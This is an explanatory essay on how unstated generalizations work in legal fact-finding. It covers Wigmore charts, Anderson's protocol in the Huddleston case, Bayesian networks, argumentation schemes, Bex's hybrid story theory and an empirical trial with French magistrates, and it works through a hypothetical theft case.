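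Dahlman thinks Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence takes the same error-minimizing approach. But the rule lets a judge exclude evidence only if its dangers *substantially* outweigh its value, so she may have to admit some evidence that does slightly more harm than good. A judge sitting without a jury has a further difficulty, because she has to learn about the evidence before deciding to ignore it.

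Experiments can test whether people overestimate how much a fact matters, but those on previous convictions have had mixed results. In the review *Prior Conviction Evidence*, Schmittat (2022) reported that a previous conviction made people more likely to judge a defendant guilty in some experiments and less likely in others. The overall effect seems to be small.

Excluding evidence can also backfire. Macleod (2023) argues that jurors who lack information may fill the gap with their biases, and he ran experiments on race and previous convictions with 1,131 mock jurors. If some jurors assume that a Black defendant has a record when nobody mentions one, a rule against mentioning records hurts Black defendants who have none.

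Dahlman's last ground, discrimination, is moral. He thinks a court should never use Somali origin as evidence of guilt, even if the statistics are sound. But when a burglary defendant's mother testifies that he was at her house at the time, Dahlman accepts the prosecutor's reply that a mother would do anything to protect her child. He distinguishes the two generalizations by their cumulative effect. If courts regularly held Somali origin against people, they would put the whole group at a systematic disadvantage, while mothers lose little when jurors doubt the alibis they give their children. The effect is greater for generalizations that apply in many situations and come easily to mind, such as those about skin color. His critical question is whether the generalization puts people in the reference class at an unfair disadvantage.

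The mother's case is more troubling than Dahlman suggests, because measuring the disadvantage to mothers leaves out the harm to her son. She is in the reference class, but he goes to prison if the jury disbelieves her. Teenagers spend many evenings at home with their mothers, so an innocent teenager may have no other alibi.

### The source and the particular case

All four of Dahlman's grounds concern the generalization itself. Floris Bex, Henry Prakken, Chris Reed and Douglas Walton, who have built formal models of arguments about evidence, list the generalization itself as one of three points of attack. Suppose a defense lawyer says it is common knowledge that people make more mistakes in the dark. The prosecutor can question whether common knowledge is a reliable source on this subject. She can attack the generalization itself by arguing that darkness doesn't cause more mistakes. Or she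 can accept the generalization but argue that it doesn't apply in this case because the witness was wearing night-vision goggles.

In *Analysing reasoning about evidence with formal models of argumentation*, Prakken applies these attacks to a Massachusetts murder case from 1901. Umilian, a farm laborer, was accused of killing another worker, Jedrusik, who had tried to prevent Umilian's marriage by writing to the priest and falsely claiming that Umilian had a wife and children in England. The priest eventually performed the marriage, but Umilian stayed angry and made threats. To treat the letter as a motive, a juror needs a premise such as "a man usually feels murderous toward someone who falsely tries to prevent his marriage". Prakken distinguishes two ways to attack the premise's source: a critic can deny that it is common knowledge, or accept that it is and argue that it is only a folk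 belief.

He also shows that the same reply can be used in two ways, with different burdens of proof. Suppose the defense says that gentle people don't usually react murderously. If it offers this as an exception to the rule, it has to show that Umilian was gentle, but it doesn't have to prove anything about him if it argues instead that the rule was never true because gentle people are common.

Prakken notes that the second argument is strictly valid only if "usually" means "almost always". For example, half of 100 men in Umilian's position might be gentle. If 20 of those gentle men and all 50 of the others feel murderous, then gentle men are common and most of them don't feel murderous, but 70 of the 100 men do. The rule is then true if it means "most" but not if it means "almost all".

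Neither the defense nor the prosecution can always escape such arguments by insisting on a premise about Umilian alone. Prakken points out that a counterexample involving two other men can't refute a premise about Umilian and Jedrusik. But a premise that narrow needs evidence of how those two men behaved in the past, which may be harder to find than evidence about people in general.

### Vague words

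People can agree on a generalization without noticing that they interpret a quantifier in it, such as "usually", differently. Suppose two jurors need to decide whether a road was slippery when a car crashed, and a witness remembers that another car's windshield wipers were on. Both jurors agree that when a car's wipers are on, it is usually raining, and that when it rains, this road is usually slippery. One juror means 60 percent of the time by "usually" and the other means 95 percent. If there is no other reason to think the road was slippery, the first juror puts the probability that it was at 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent, and the second at 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, so they reach opposite conclusions from premises they both accept. Asking each other for rough percentages would expose the problem, but rereading the premises would not.

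"More probable" is vague too. A generalization is true by Dahlman's definition even if the evidence raises the probability by only one percentage point. In his drug-trial example, the prosecutor says that three previous convictions make guilt "substantially more probable". A judge could accept that the convictions make guilt slightly more probable and still reject the prosecutor's argument. Dahlman calls this rejection non-categorical, because it leaves room for a more modest argument from the same evidence.

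The words for classes can cause similar trouble. Someone may agree that children are unreliable witnesses while thinking of a four-year-old, when the witness in the case is 12. Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues studied how persuasive people found arguments with vague and specific versions of classes such as children and intoxicated people. They observed prototype effects, in which people's judgments about a class depended on the members they considered typical. The results were mixed, though, and sometimes contradicted what would be expected if people reasoned well.

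### Grading a belief by its tests

An auditor often can't say whether a generalization is true, because nobody has checked. L. Jonathan Cohen, the philosopher who imagined the rodeo, proposed grading a generalization by the tests it has survived. As Levi (2008) explains in *Laurence Jonathan Cohen*, the investigator lists the circumstances that might make the generalization fail and ranks them by importance. She first looks for exceptions in normal circumstances, then varies the most important circumstance, then the next one as well, and so on. A generalization that survives the first i of n levels of testing has a grade of i/n.

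The premise that people correctly recognize a neighbor they see in the street could be tested at four levels, first in normal circumstances and then with changes in distance, light and stress. If researchers find no mistakes in normal circumstances, the premise has a grade of 1/4. If they still find none at greater distances, it rises to 2/4. If some people then make mistakes at dusk, the premise fails the third test but keeps its grade of 2/4, because it still holds in daylight at the distances tested. But the prosecutor can't rely on it for a witness who saw Dan at dusk.

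Cohen's grades follow different rules from ordinary probabilities. If a conclusion has a probability of 10 percent, its denial has 90 percent, but both can have a grade of zero if no tested generalization supports either. Ordinary probability also falls as uncertain claims are combined, so two independent claims with a probability of 90 percent each have an 81 percent chance of both being true. In Cohen's system, the pair takes the lower of the two grades. He thought this suited courts better, and *Cohen on Inductive Probability and the Law of Evidence* describes the six paradoxes that he believed arise from applying mathematical probability there.

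Levi presents his tests for generalizations of the form "all Rs are Ss", so a single exception counts as a failure. "People who run from a theft are often the thieves" has plenty of exceptions and doesn't fit this form. To grade it, an investigator would have to write the exceptions into the premise as conditions, such as that the person wasn't running for a bus or away from trouble. This would be useful but could take a long time. She would also have to rely on her own background beliefs to decide which circumstances matter most, and some of those beliefs may be untested too.

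### What data can settle

Researchers can test by experiment whether darkness causes mistakes about color, because they know the van's real color. Questions about guilt are harder to study, but they are also factual, and better data would help answer them.

A court can't decide from data alone how strong its evidence has to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a formula under which a court should convict only if the probability of guilt is greater than 1/(1 + A/C), where A is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and C is the harm of convicting an innocent one. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 91 percent. If it's twice as bad, the threshold is 67 percent. Two jurors who accept the same figures about people who run from thefts could therefore disagree about whether to convict Dan, because they differ on how bad each mistake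 would be.

Other moral objections don't depend on the strength of the evidence. Rule 404 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence bars lawyers from using a person's character to prove that he acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, character is probably sometimes informative about behavior, but the law may have moral or policy reasons for forbidding the inference anyway. The encyclopedia quotes the saying "give a dog a bad name and hang him for it".

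In *Generalisations, Causal Relationships, and Moral Responsibility*, Picinali discusses an argument, based on the defendant's autonomy, that a court wrongs him if it proves his guilt from how other members of his group behave, including other people with previous convictions. Picinali thinks Mike Redmayne's book *Character in the Criminal Trial* successfully rebuts this argument. If the argument applied to every group, it would amount to particularism and also exclude the generalization about people who run.

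The 39 percent of Swedish judges who rejected the generalization about previous convictions could have thought it either false or unfair. Better statistics showing that it is true should change the mind of a judge who thinks it false, but they give no reason to change to a judge who thinks it unfair.

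## How a Wigmore chart brings generalizations into view

A critic can ask whether a generalization is false, too broad, biasing or unfair only after someone has written it down. In 1913 John Henry Wigmore, a law professor at Northwestern University, published a method for charting all the evidence in a trial. Later scholars revised it to include the unstated premises.

### Wigmore's own charts

Wigmore thought that lawyers knew the rules about which evidence a jury may hear but had no method for working out what that evidence proves. *The Logic of Forensic Proof*, Roberts and Aitken's guide for British judges, lawyers and forensic scientists, quotes his aim to "lift into consciousness and to state in words the reasons" why a mass of evidence persuades people.

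A Wigmore chart consists of a key list, which numbers every proposition in the argument, and a diagram, which uses those numbers to show which propositions support or undermine others. Wigmore drew testimony as squares, most other facts as circles and explanations as triangles, and he used many other marks to show how strongly the analyst believed each item.

*Wigmore's Chart Method* (Goodwin, 2000) reproduces part of Wigmore's chart for the case of Umilian, the farm laborer accused of killing Jedrusik. The top proposition is that Umilian felt murderous toward Jedrusik. Wigmore put the false letter to the priest below it, as support. The entry to the left, that the priest performed the marriage in the end, weakens the inference, since Umilian would then not have had a strong wish for revenge. Wigmore put two replies to the right: the two men still met every day, so Umilian must have stayed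 resentful, and Umilian's wife was still there, so the jealousy probably continued.

That part of the chart doesn't include the premise that men usually feel murderous toward someone who falsely tries to stop their marriage. Wigmore left such premises out on purpose. He accepted that anyone could turn an inference from evidence into a deduction by adding a general premise, but he called this "useless". The court would then have to decide whether to accept the premise, and he thought this would bring it back to the question it started with. He made an exception for premises with support of their own, such as an expert's testimony that nobody could see clearly from where a witness stood.

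Wigmore tested an inference by looking for other explanations of the evidence and asking whether anything ruled them out. In an example Goodwin adapts from the Roman teacher Quintilian, a man has blood on his cloak, and someone infers that he was involved in a stabbing. The general premise would be that people with bloody cloaks have probably been involved in stabbings. Goodwin has little experience to judge this by and suspects it is false. Asking how else the blood could have got there is easier. The man might have sacrificed a chicken, but his neighbor testifies that he is an atheist and never sacrifices. He might have had a nosebleed, but a doctor examined his nose and found it healthy.

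Wigmore's criticism is fair when a premise only repeats the inference in general terms. But listing other explanations isn't enough. A juror who realizes that people also run out of fear or to catch a bus still has to judge how often they run for those reasons, and that judgment determines whether she should use "usually" or "sometimes" in a generalization about people who run. Goodwin also thinks Wigmore overstated his case, because lawyers do argue in court about common-sense premises.

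### The revised method

Anderson, Schum and Twining divide their version of the method into seven steps, which Roberts and Aitken explain in detail. Their version needs only about ten symbols, including G for a generalization. Each generalization gets its own number in the key list.

The analyst starts by defining her standpoint, which covers who she is, what stage the case has reached, what information she can get and what she wants it for. A detective on the evening of the theft wants to know where to look next, while a juror has to decide whether the evidence she has heard is enough. Roberts and Aitken advise beginners to take the position of a historian, who asks only what happened and can ignore the rules of evidence.

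She then writes the ultimate probandum as exactly as she can. "Dan took the phone" could be true even if "the evidence proves beyond reasonable doubt that Dan took the phone" is false, so an analyst who switches from one to the other will answer the wrong question. "Dan stole the phone" is a third claim, since he might have taken it thinking it was his.

The third step is to divide the ultimate probandum into penultimate probanda, the interim probanda one level below it, which must all be true for it to be true. For murder, Roberts and Aitken list four: the victim is dead, the accused caused the death, he did so intentionally, and he had no lawful justification or excuse. To prove that Dan stole the phone, a prosecutor would need a similar set, including that the phone belonged to someone else and that Dan meant to keep it.

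Next, the analyst chooses the strongest theory of the case for each side, which is a short statement of what that side says happened. The prosecutor might say that Dan grabbed the phone and ran before anyone could catch him, and the defense might say that someone else took it and the shout frightened Dan. The analyst uses these two theories to decide which facts belong on the chart, because she can't examine every way of combining the evidence. Schum pointed out that *n* items form 2ⁿ − (*n* + 1) combinations of two or more, so five items form 26 combinations and fifty form more than 1,100 trillion.

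In the fifth and sixth steps she records the evidence as numbered propositions, each making a single claim, and draws the chart. She usually goes back and forth between the two steps, because drawing an arrow often makes her notice that a proposition is missing. Every line of support has to end in something the court can use, such as testimony, an object in the courtroom, a fact the judge accepts without proof, a generalization, or an assumption the analyst has marked as one. In the last step she looks for gaps and errors and examines the critical links closely.

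### A chart of the case against Dan

The prosecutor can put her argument in one sentence: a witness saw Dan running from the spot, so he took the phone. A key list for that argument might read:

1. Dan took the phone.
2. Dan felt guilty about something.
3. Dan fled, meaning that he ran so that nobody would catch him.
4. Dan ran away, meaning that he was at the spot when the phone disappeared and ran from it.
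5. Dan was running, with the spot behind him, just after the shout.
6. The witness testifies that she heard a shout and saw Dan running from the spot.
7. (G) Witnesses who say they saw a particular person running at dusk are usually right.
8. (G) People running with such a spot behind them, just after a shout, usually started from it.
9. (G) People who run away from the scene of a theft, just after a shout, often do so to avoid capture.
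10. (G) People who run to avoid capture usually feel guilty about something.
11. (G) People who feel guilty as they flee the scene of a theft usually committed it.
12. The shout frightened Dan, and he ran to get away from trouble.
13. (G) Bystanders who hear a shout in the dusk often get frightened and run.

In the chart below, each upward arrow leads from support to a conclusion, and a plus sign joins a proposition to the generalization it needs. Square brackets mark testimony. The sideways arrow leads to the defense's explanation.

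```
 1            took the phone
 ↑
 2  + 11G     felt guilty
 ↑
 3  + 10G     fled
 ↑
 4  + 9G      ran away   →   12 + 13G   frightened
 ↑
 5  + 8G      ran
 ↑
[6] + 7G      testimony
```

The step from 6 to 5 combines two questions that Roberts and Aitken separate: whether a witness believes what she says and whether she is right. A more detailed chart would put "the witness believes that she saw Dan running" between 6 and 5, with one generalization about honesty and another about eyesight. In Sherman Townsend's trial the witness was lying, so a critic who asked only about the lighting would have missed the problem.

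The step from 5 to 4 can fail, though it looks trivial. Someone who had sprinted past the spot to catch a bus would also have had it behind him when the witness looked up.

The prosecutor moves from what Dan did to why he did it in going from 4 to 3, but the witness couldn't see why. She then assumes, in going from 3 to 2, that people who avoid capture feel guilty about something. Roberts and Aitken mention a man who runs from a British police officer partly because he comes from a country where corrupt police extort money from innocent people. Even if Dan felt guilty, it may have been about something else, such as cannabis in his pocket. Anderson allows for this when he makes the flight generalization specific to a case, asking whether the suspect's hurried departure is evidence of a guilty mind about "the particular crime charged".

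Invented numbers can help to locate the weakest link. In the earlier figures for Dan's street, 3,200 people ran away from 1,000 thefts, and 800 of them were the thieves. Suppose all 800 thieves fled and felt guilty. Of the 2,400 innocent people, suppose 2,000 ran because they were frightened, were chasing the thief or wanted to catch a bus, 200 fled because they thought someone would blame them, and 200 fled because they felt guilty about something else. Then 1,200 of the 3,200 runners were fleeing (37.5 percent), 1,000 of those felt guilty (83 percent), and 800 of those were thieves (80 percent). Multiplying the three shares gives 25 percent, the same one in four as before.

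On these figures the weakest link is the one from running away to fleeing, because a shout that makes a thief run also gives everyone else a reason to run. The step from fleeing to guilt would be much weaker, and might be the weakest, on a street where the police stopped and searched young men every night, because many innocent people there might run to avoid capture.

The inference from running away to fleeing is easy to miss in ordinary speech, because "he fled the scene" describes both the running and the reason for it. A witness who says this is testifying to proposition 3, although she saw only what proposition 5 describes. If the jurors write down "fled", they skip two steps, including the weakest one in the case.

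The defense has put its explanation at that link. Wigmore distinguished three ways of replying to an assertion. An explanation accepts the fact but gives another reason for it, as proposition 12 does. A denial rejects the fact, for instance by saying that Dan wasn't in the street. A rival introduces new facts, such as another man trying to sell the phone an hour later, to support a different conclusion. In a criminal trial the defense doesn't have to prove its explanation, only raise a reasonable doubt. But the chart shows that proposition 12 rests only on a generalization about bystanders, with no testimony under it, so Dan's lawyer may want to find evidence to support it.

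Every upward arrow means "supports", not "happened before" or "caused". If the prosecutor is right, Dan took the phone, felt guilty and fled, and the witness later described his flight, so causal arrows would point down the page. On a chart with both kinds of arrow, a reader couldn't tell whether an arrow between guilt and flight meant that guilt made Dan flee or that his flight is evidence of guilt. The two claims need different generalizations, and Anderson's two versions of the belief about flight help to prevent this confusion about direction. Roberts and Aitken say that people learning the method often slip into telling a story. They suggest reading a finished chart downward with "because" and upward with "and therefore". A link that makes sense only with "and then" doesn't belong on the chart.

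### Anderson's protocol and the *Huddleston* case

Anderson's protocol has four steps, and an analyst can use it on one or two inferences without charting a whole trial. The analyst clarifies her standpoint, states the proposition to be justified, states the propositions that are supposed to justify it, and writes out the generalizations that connect them, as both a general premise and a context-specific one. Anderson notes that the specific version sometimes comes first, particularly when the analyst is an advocate. The advocate then looks for a general belief that makes it seem plausible.

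He applied the protocol to *Huddleston v. United States*, the case about the stolen videocassettes. He took the standpoint of an academic studying the Supreme Court's reasoning, so he worked mainly from the facts in its opinion. He wanted to justify two propositions: that the televisions Wesby supplied in February were stolen, and that Huddleston knew in April that the tapes were stolen.

Anderson's general premise for the televisions was that goods from a supplier of stolen goods are "almost certainly" or "probably" stolen. It seemed right to him, although he had never dealt with such a supplier. When he narrowed it to a supplier who later made two deliveries of stolen goods, he couldn't choose between "many", "most" and "some". Only "most" would clearly make it likely that the televisions were stolen. Anderson argues that if jurors would probably share his uncertainty, a judge has reason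 to worry that they will misjudge the evidence. He also argues that she wouldn't see this risk unless she wrote the premise out.

According to the lower court's opinion, Wesby drove a truck, which makes the choice even harder. Anderson's intuition was that truck drivers have unusually good opportunities both to get stolen goods and to buy cheap lots from firms in trouble, and he didn't know how he would weigh the two as a juror.

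He also found premises that favored Huddleston. The government had traced the tapes and the appliances to their sources and proved they were stolen, but it offered no such proof for the televisions. If the government can usually find out whether suspect goods are stolen, and if parties usually fail to present easily available evidence because it wouldn't help them, then the missing proof suggests the televisions were legitimate. The Court relied on their low price, $28 each for 12-inch black-and-white sets, but no reported evidence showed that $28 was low for a wholesale or liquidation sale in 1985.

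The second proposition, about what Huddleston knew, needs a premise about people who repeatedly sell stolen goods from one source. Anderson wrote that such a person "knew", "almost certainly knew" or "probably knew" that the goods were stolen, whatever the supplier had told him, and added "or should have known" in brackets. The government had to prove that Huddleston knew, not just that he should have known. Huddleston testified that Wesby had assured him the goods were legitimate. A juror might think that a sensible man would have been suspicious, and then treat that judgment about how Huddleston ought to have behaved as a finding that he knew. The jury deliberated for two days, acquitted him of selling stolen tapes and convicted him of possessing them, so this mistake could have decided the case.

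Anderson then wrote four context-specific versions of the premise. One is about people who sell stolen goods for someone else. The other three add that the supplier provided other stolen goods earlier, later, or both. Separating them exposed the problem with the May appliances, which came too late for Huddleston to have learned anything from them in April.

A lower-court judge had quoted a different premise, Judge Learned Hand's claim that "thieves are unlikely to risk repeated transactions with innocent buyers". This premise makes the May delivery more relevant, because the delivery then suggests that Wesby trusted Huddleston. But Anderson points out that the delivery would show only what Wesby believed about Huddleston's knowledge. The inference also depends on Wesby being the thief and on the assumption that he would pass up a gullible buyer who had already sold goods for him.

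Writing the argument out this way also reveals that it uses some evidence twice. The jury could infer that the televisions were stolen partly from the fact that the tapes were, and then use the stolen televisions as evidence that Huddleston knew the tapes were stolen. Anderson asks how much the televisions can add. Suppose a juror thinks, mainly because of the tapes and appliances, that there is a 60 percent chance the televisions were stolen. Any conclusion she draws from them then has to allow for a 40 percent chance that they weren't stolen, although she is supposed to be sure of Huddleston's guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

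### Truth, strength and the analyst's choices

To draw a chart, the analyst has to write down each premise and decide where it belongs in the argument. The chart doesn't show whether a premise is true or how strong it is. Wigmore had symbols for strong and weak inferences, but Roberts and Aitken advise leaving them out, because they record only the analyst's impressions, and she may stop questioning an impression once she has drawn it. The number of arrows isn't a measure of strength either, since a conclusion with five lines of support may be weaker than one that rests on a single reliable eyewitness. According to Leclerc, Verges and Vial (2022), graphical methods still have difficulty avoiding biased judgment. An analyst who believes that 19-year-olds who hang about at dusk are up to no good can still draw a tidy chart that includes that belief.

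Two analysts may also write different premises for the same evidence. The chart of Dan's case goes through guilt, but a hardened thief may feel none, so another analyst might drop proposition 2 and go straight from fleeing to taking the phone. A third might use a single step from running away to theft, as Anderson does in discussing flight. None of them has made a mistake. The single step is easier to check, because a researcher could count runners and thieves without knowing how anyone felt, but it doesn't help the analyst see where the inference goes wrong. Tillers and Schum (1988), in *Charting New Territory in Judicial Proof*, called a science of proof "more like a map of the mind than a map of the world". A Wigmore chart maps the analyst's mind, so if she charts a juror's verdict, she gets premises that would support it, but the juror may have relied on something else.

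The most common complaint is that the charts are too complicated. Roberts and Aitken estimate that 20 or 30 propositions are enough for useful progress. They put a reasonably complete analysis of a decided case at about 250 to 300, and say a famous case could take more than a thousand. Goodwin once received a chart with 613 propositions, and she reports that another teacher's student produced one 37 feet long. Revision can also go on indefinitely. Robertson, a lawyer who used the method, warned in 1990 that it "can become a form of compulsive behaviour".

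Defenders of the method answer that the complexity was already in the reasoning. Roberts and Aitken make a good case for this with a trivial example. Someone asks a woman the time, and she looks at her wrist and says it's half past one. Their chart of the inference from her answer to the conclusion that it was half past one has eleven propositions, and they don't consider it complete. It leaves out, for example, the assumption that she doesn't keep her watch 15 minutes fast to avoid being late for meetings.

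Twining and his co-authors also tell analysts to be selective by "going for the jugular", which means concentrating on the strongest arguments available to each side. Anderson agrees that no advocate has time to analyze every part of a case this way, and he thinks no judge or jury should try. He would have lawyers do it for the few points on which a case depends and present the results in court.

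This advice is sensible, but an analyst who selects the critical links beforehand will tend to choose premises she already doubts and leave out the ones she takes for granted. Someone who went straight to the question of whether guilty people run might never have separated running away from fleeing. A language model could draft a long key list quickly, which would reduce the need to select, but someone would still have to judge its premises.

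Tillers and Schum have a different objection. They admire Wigmore's account of how propositions relate to one another, but they argue that it doesn't adequately represent the legal ordering of evidence or take account of time. It therefore works only while the issues and the evidence stay fixed, and in a real investigation they keep changing. If the police found camera footage of the street a week after the theft, an analyst would have to redraw Dan's chart, and the old chart would not have helped her decide where to look for the footage. Anderson's chart of *Huddleston* illustrates the problem with time. It uses the same kind of arrow to connect the February televisions and the May appliances to Huddleston's knowledge in April, and the dates appear only in the key list.

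Goodwin adds that, in her experience, charts work well for testing whether someone did something, but badly when there is a rival theory of the whole case. Suppose Dan's lawyer argues that the witness took the phone herself, shouted to draw attention and then blamed the first person who ran. This theory explains the shout, the running and the testimony, so the analyst has to attach it separately to each. Repeating the whole supporting argument every time makes the chart unwieldy, but writing only "the witness framed Dan" hides how well the evidence supports the theory.

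## Other ways to diagram evidence, and whether diagrams improve judgment

A Wigmore chart gets unwieldy when the defense has a rival theory of the whole case, and it doesn't show how strong each premise is. Other diagrams handle one or both of these problems better. They also put the generalization in different places. This is easiest to see in a single step from the case against Dan, the inference from his running to his having taken the phone.

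### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of things someone is unsure about, with arrows between those that directly depend on each other and a table of probabilities for each thing. A network for this step has one point for whether Dan took the phone and another for whether he ran. The arrow goes from the theft to the running, the opposite direction from an arrow on a Wigmore chart. The analyst has to estimate how likely Dan was to run if he took the phone, and how likely if he didn't.

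Suppose that before considering the running, she thinks there is a 5 percent chance that Dan is the thief. She also estimates (using new invented figures) that thieves run 80 percent of the time and innocent passers-by 10 percent. The likelihood ratio is 80/10, or 8. Verheij, Bex and colleagues, in *Arguments, scenarios and probabilities*, give a form of Bayes' theorem in which the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. The odds that Dan is the thief start at 1 to 19. Multiplying by 8 makes them 8 to 19, a probability of 8/27, or about 30 percent. If innocent passers-by run 40 percent of the time, the ratio is only 2. The odds become 2 to 19, and the probability is 2/21, or about 9.5 percent.

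In the network, the analyst states how often thieves run and how often innocent people run, then calculates how often runners are thieves, instead of including the premise that people who run from thefts are often the thieves. This prevents the mistake Anderson warned about, of treating "thieves often flee" as if it meant "people who flee are often thieves". She must also give a figure for innocent people, whom a juror thinking about flight may never consider, and that figure can matter more than the one for thieves. If thieves ran 90 percent of the time instead of 80, the chance that Dan is guilty would rise only from 30 to 32 percent. If innocent passers-by ran 2 percent of the time instead of 10, it would rise to 68 percent. Schum (1999), in *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, describes many such tests on likelihood ratios, in which some large changes to an estimate hardly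 affected the result and some tiny ones changed it greatly.

The analyst can also split the figure for innocent people by adding a point for whether a bus was about to leave. Suppose a bus is about to leave on 20 percent of evenings. Innocent passers-by run 40 percent of the time when a bus is leaving and 2.5 percent of the time otherwise, which averages 10 percent. Thieves run 80 percent of the time either way. If the timetable shows that a bus was leaving, the chance that Dan is the thief falls from 30 to 9.5 percent. Statisticians call this explaining away, because the bus accounts for the running. If there was no bus, the chance rises to 63 percent.

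Schum calls evidence like the timetable ancillary. It helps to test whether a generalization applies in this case but has no direct bearing on the theft. He and the statistician Jay Kadane analyzed the evidence against Sacco and Vanzetti, two anarchists whom Massachusetts executed in 1927 for a murder during a robbery. They classed 231 of the 395 items as ancillary.

A finished network shows the figure of 10 percent but not where it came from. The calculation is the same whether someone counted cases in a year of camera footage or guessed. Verheij and colleagues work through a Dutch murder case with much better figures. More than a decade after the killing of a 16-year-old girl, the police asked over 8,000 local men for DNA samples, and one man's profile matched a blood trace on her coat. The probability that a random man would match was about 1 in 1,500 billion billion. Even with starting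 odds of 1 to 8,000, the match makes it practically certain that the blood was his.

But this calculation leaves out laboratory mistakes. It relies on the generalization that laboratories don't mix up samples, which is easy to overlook when a number has 20 zeros. Suppose contamination produced a false match in one test out of 10,000. The likelihood ratio would then be about 10,000, and the match alone would put the probability at only 56 percent. The man also confessed and knew details of the crime, so the case against him didn't depend on the match alone.

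In *R v T*, the English Court of Appeal restricted the use of Bayes' theorem to evidence with a solid statistical basis, such as DNA. Nobody has figures of that quality for people who run from thefts. A juror who refuses to give a figure still relies on some rough idea of how often innocent people run, as supporters of Bayesian networks can point out. But if she turns that idea into "30 percent", she may trust the number more than the guesses behind it justify.

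An analyst who leaves out an arrow between two events is also relying on a generalization, that neither event makes the other more likely. A pediatrician made this kind of assumption when he testified against Sally Clark, an English solicitor whom a jury wrongly convicted of murdering her two baby sons. He said that the chance of two natural cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million, which he calculated by squaring the estimated chance of one such death. This calculation is valid only if a family that has lost one baby this way is no more likely than others to lose a second, and genes or conditions at home could easily make that false.

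### Argumentation logic

In argumentation logic, the generalization is a rule that someone can state and attack. The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin gave the idea its best-known form in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). He used "warrant" for the general statement that permits a step from data to a claim, and "backing" for the support for that statement. In Dan's case, the data are that he ran, the claim is that he took the phone, and the warrant is that people who run from the scene of a theft are often the thieves. Police records of who ran and who was guilty could serve as backing.

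Logicians write the warrant as a defeasible rule: if someone ran from the scene of a theft, then presumably he committed it. "Defeasible" means that further information can overturn the conclusion even though the rule remains acceptable in general.

Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher, collected common patterns of argument, called argumentation schemes, and attached critical questions to each. The scheme for expert opinion allows people to believe a statement if an expert on the subject makes it. One critical question is what other experts say. As Verheij and colleagues point out, critics asked this several times about the statistics in the case of Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse whom the courts wrongly convicted of murdering patients. An analyst could write a similar scheme for flight, with questions such as these:

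- Did the person start from the scene, or only pass it?
- Did he have another reason to run?
- Did other people run too?

Questions like these can bring to mind an innocent explanation that no juror has considered, but they help only with doubts that occurred to whoever wrote the list.

The logic also tracks attacks and replies. If Dan's lawyer shows that a bus was leaving, she undercuts the step from running to theft, though she doesn't prove that Dan is innocent. Unless the prosecutor has an answer, his argument is "overruled". If he then proves that the last bus had left an hour earlier, her objection fails and his argument is "justified" again. When two arguments for opposite conclusions attack each other and neither is stronger, both are only "defensible".

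These verdicts leave out how probable anything is. In the Bayesian network, news of the bus cut the chance of guilt from 30 to 9.5 percent, but here it removes the prosecutor's argument altogether. A more worrying problem is that before anyone mentioned the bus, the prosecutor's argument counted as justified because nobody had attacked it, even though Dan was probably innocent on the invented figures. Some versions of the logic let an analyst rank arguments by strength, but she still needs a good reason for her ranking.

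### The hybrid theory

Argument diagrams also break up the story of what happened. Bex, van Koppen and colleagues (2010), in *A hybrid formal theory of arguments, stories and criminal evidence*, illustrate this with the Dutch case of Danny Rijkbloem. After his girlfriend, Nicole Lammers, left him, she and her parents went to his house to collect her things. A fight broke out, and her father died of a gunshot to the head. In the prosecution's story, Rijkbloem pulled out a gun and shot her father. In Rijkbloem's story, Nicole's mother took a gun from her purse and threatened him, and it went off when he pushed her hand away.

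An argument diagram for the prosecution shows "Rijkbloem had a gun" and "Rijkbloem fired" as separate reasons for concluding that he killed the father. It doesn't show that he needed the gun in order to fire, and it leaves out the quarrel that led to the shooting.

Bex's hybrid theory combines stories and arguments using two kinds of generalization. Causal generalizations link the events of a story, as in "being shot in the head can cause a person to die". Evidential generalizations connect evidence to an event in the story, as in "witnesses usually speak the truth". In *Arguments, Stories And Evidence* (2010), Bex and Bart Verheij add that people rely on story schemes, which are typical sequences of events. A murder story usually has a motive, for instance, so a listener notices when one is missing.

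In the prosecution's story, Dan took the phone, someone shouted, and he ran. The generalization that thieves run when someone raises the alarm is now a causal link. In the defense's story, the shout frightened Dan and he ran, which depends on a different causal link. The witness's testimony supports the claim that Dan ran in both stories, through the same evidential generalization about witnesses. An analyst who draws the stories side by side can see that both explain why Dan ran, but that the defense's story doesn't explain how the phone disappeared unless it includes another thief.

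The diagram doesn't show her how often thieves or frightened bystanders run, so it doesn't help her decide whether the running makes theft eight times as likely or only twice. Bex and colleagues would have her compare stories by their fit with the evidence and their coherence, which includes their plausibility given common knowledge. A prejudice can easily affect her sense of what is plausible. The prosecution's story about Rijkbloem fits the belief that petty criminals often solve problems with violence. Rijkbloem was also Surinamese, and the paper's examples of generalizations include the belief that people from Suriname are more prone to crime than native Dutch people. An analyst who held that belief might find the prosecution's story more natural and never write down why.

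The theory became the basis for AVERs, a program for Dutch crime analysts. Van den Braak, van Oostendorp and colleagues, in *Representing narrative and testimonial knowledge in sense-making software for crime analysis*, tested whether people understand its two kinds of arrow. They asked 14 law students and 13 doctoral students with law degrees to label each arrow with its meaning. Participants usually understood causal links, whether the arrow went from cause to effect (85 percent of answers) or from effect to cause (78 percent). They understood 71 percent of the arrows from a witness's statement to the event, but only 56 percent of those from the event to the statement. Bayesian networks normally use an arrow from the event to the statement, so a judge without training might well misread one. The experiment was small and didn't test whether the diagrams led to better conclusions.

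### A trial with French magistrates

Wigmore designed his charts for judges and lawyers, but hardly any of them took up the method, and Twining called the proposal a "lead balloon". Leclerc, Vergès and Vial (2022), in *Turning a graphical method of evidential reasoning into an operational tool*, found no indication that judges ever relied on the method to improve their work.

Unlike most writers on the subject, Leclerc and colleagues tried the method with practicing judges. In 2019, they taught a simplified form of Wigmore's charts to 15 magistrates from the Lyon and Grenoble courts of appeal, using the complete files from two real cases. In one, a man said that his neighbor, whom the researchers call Lambert, had stabbed him. In the other, prosecutors accused a hotel maid, Caro, of stealing a €30,000 watch from a guest's room.

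The researchers collected the magistrates' opinions in a questionnaire and in discussions. They describe no control group that studied the files without charts, and they didn't measure whether charting made verdicts more accurate. These cases weren't suitable for measuring accuracy, because nobody knows for certain what happened in them. One court convicted Lambert and another acquitted him, and the police never found the watch.

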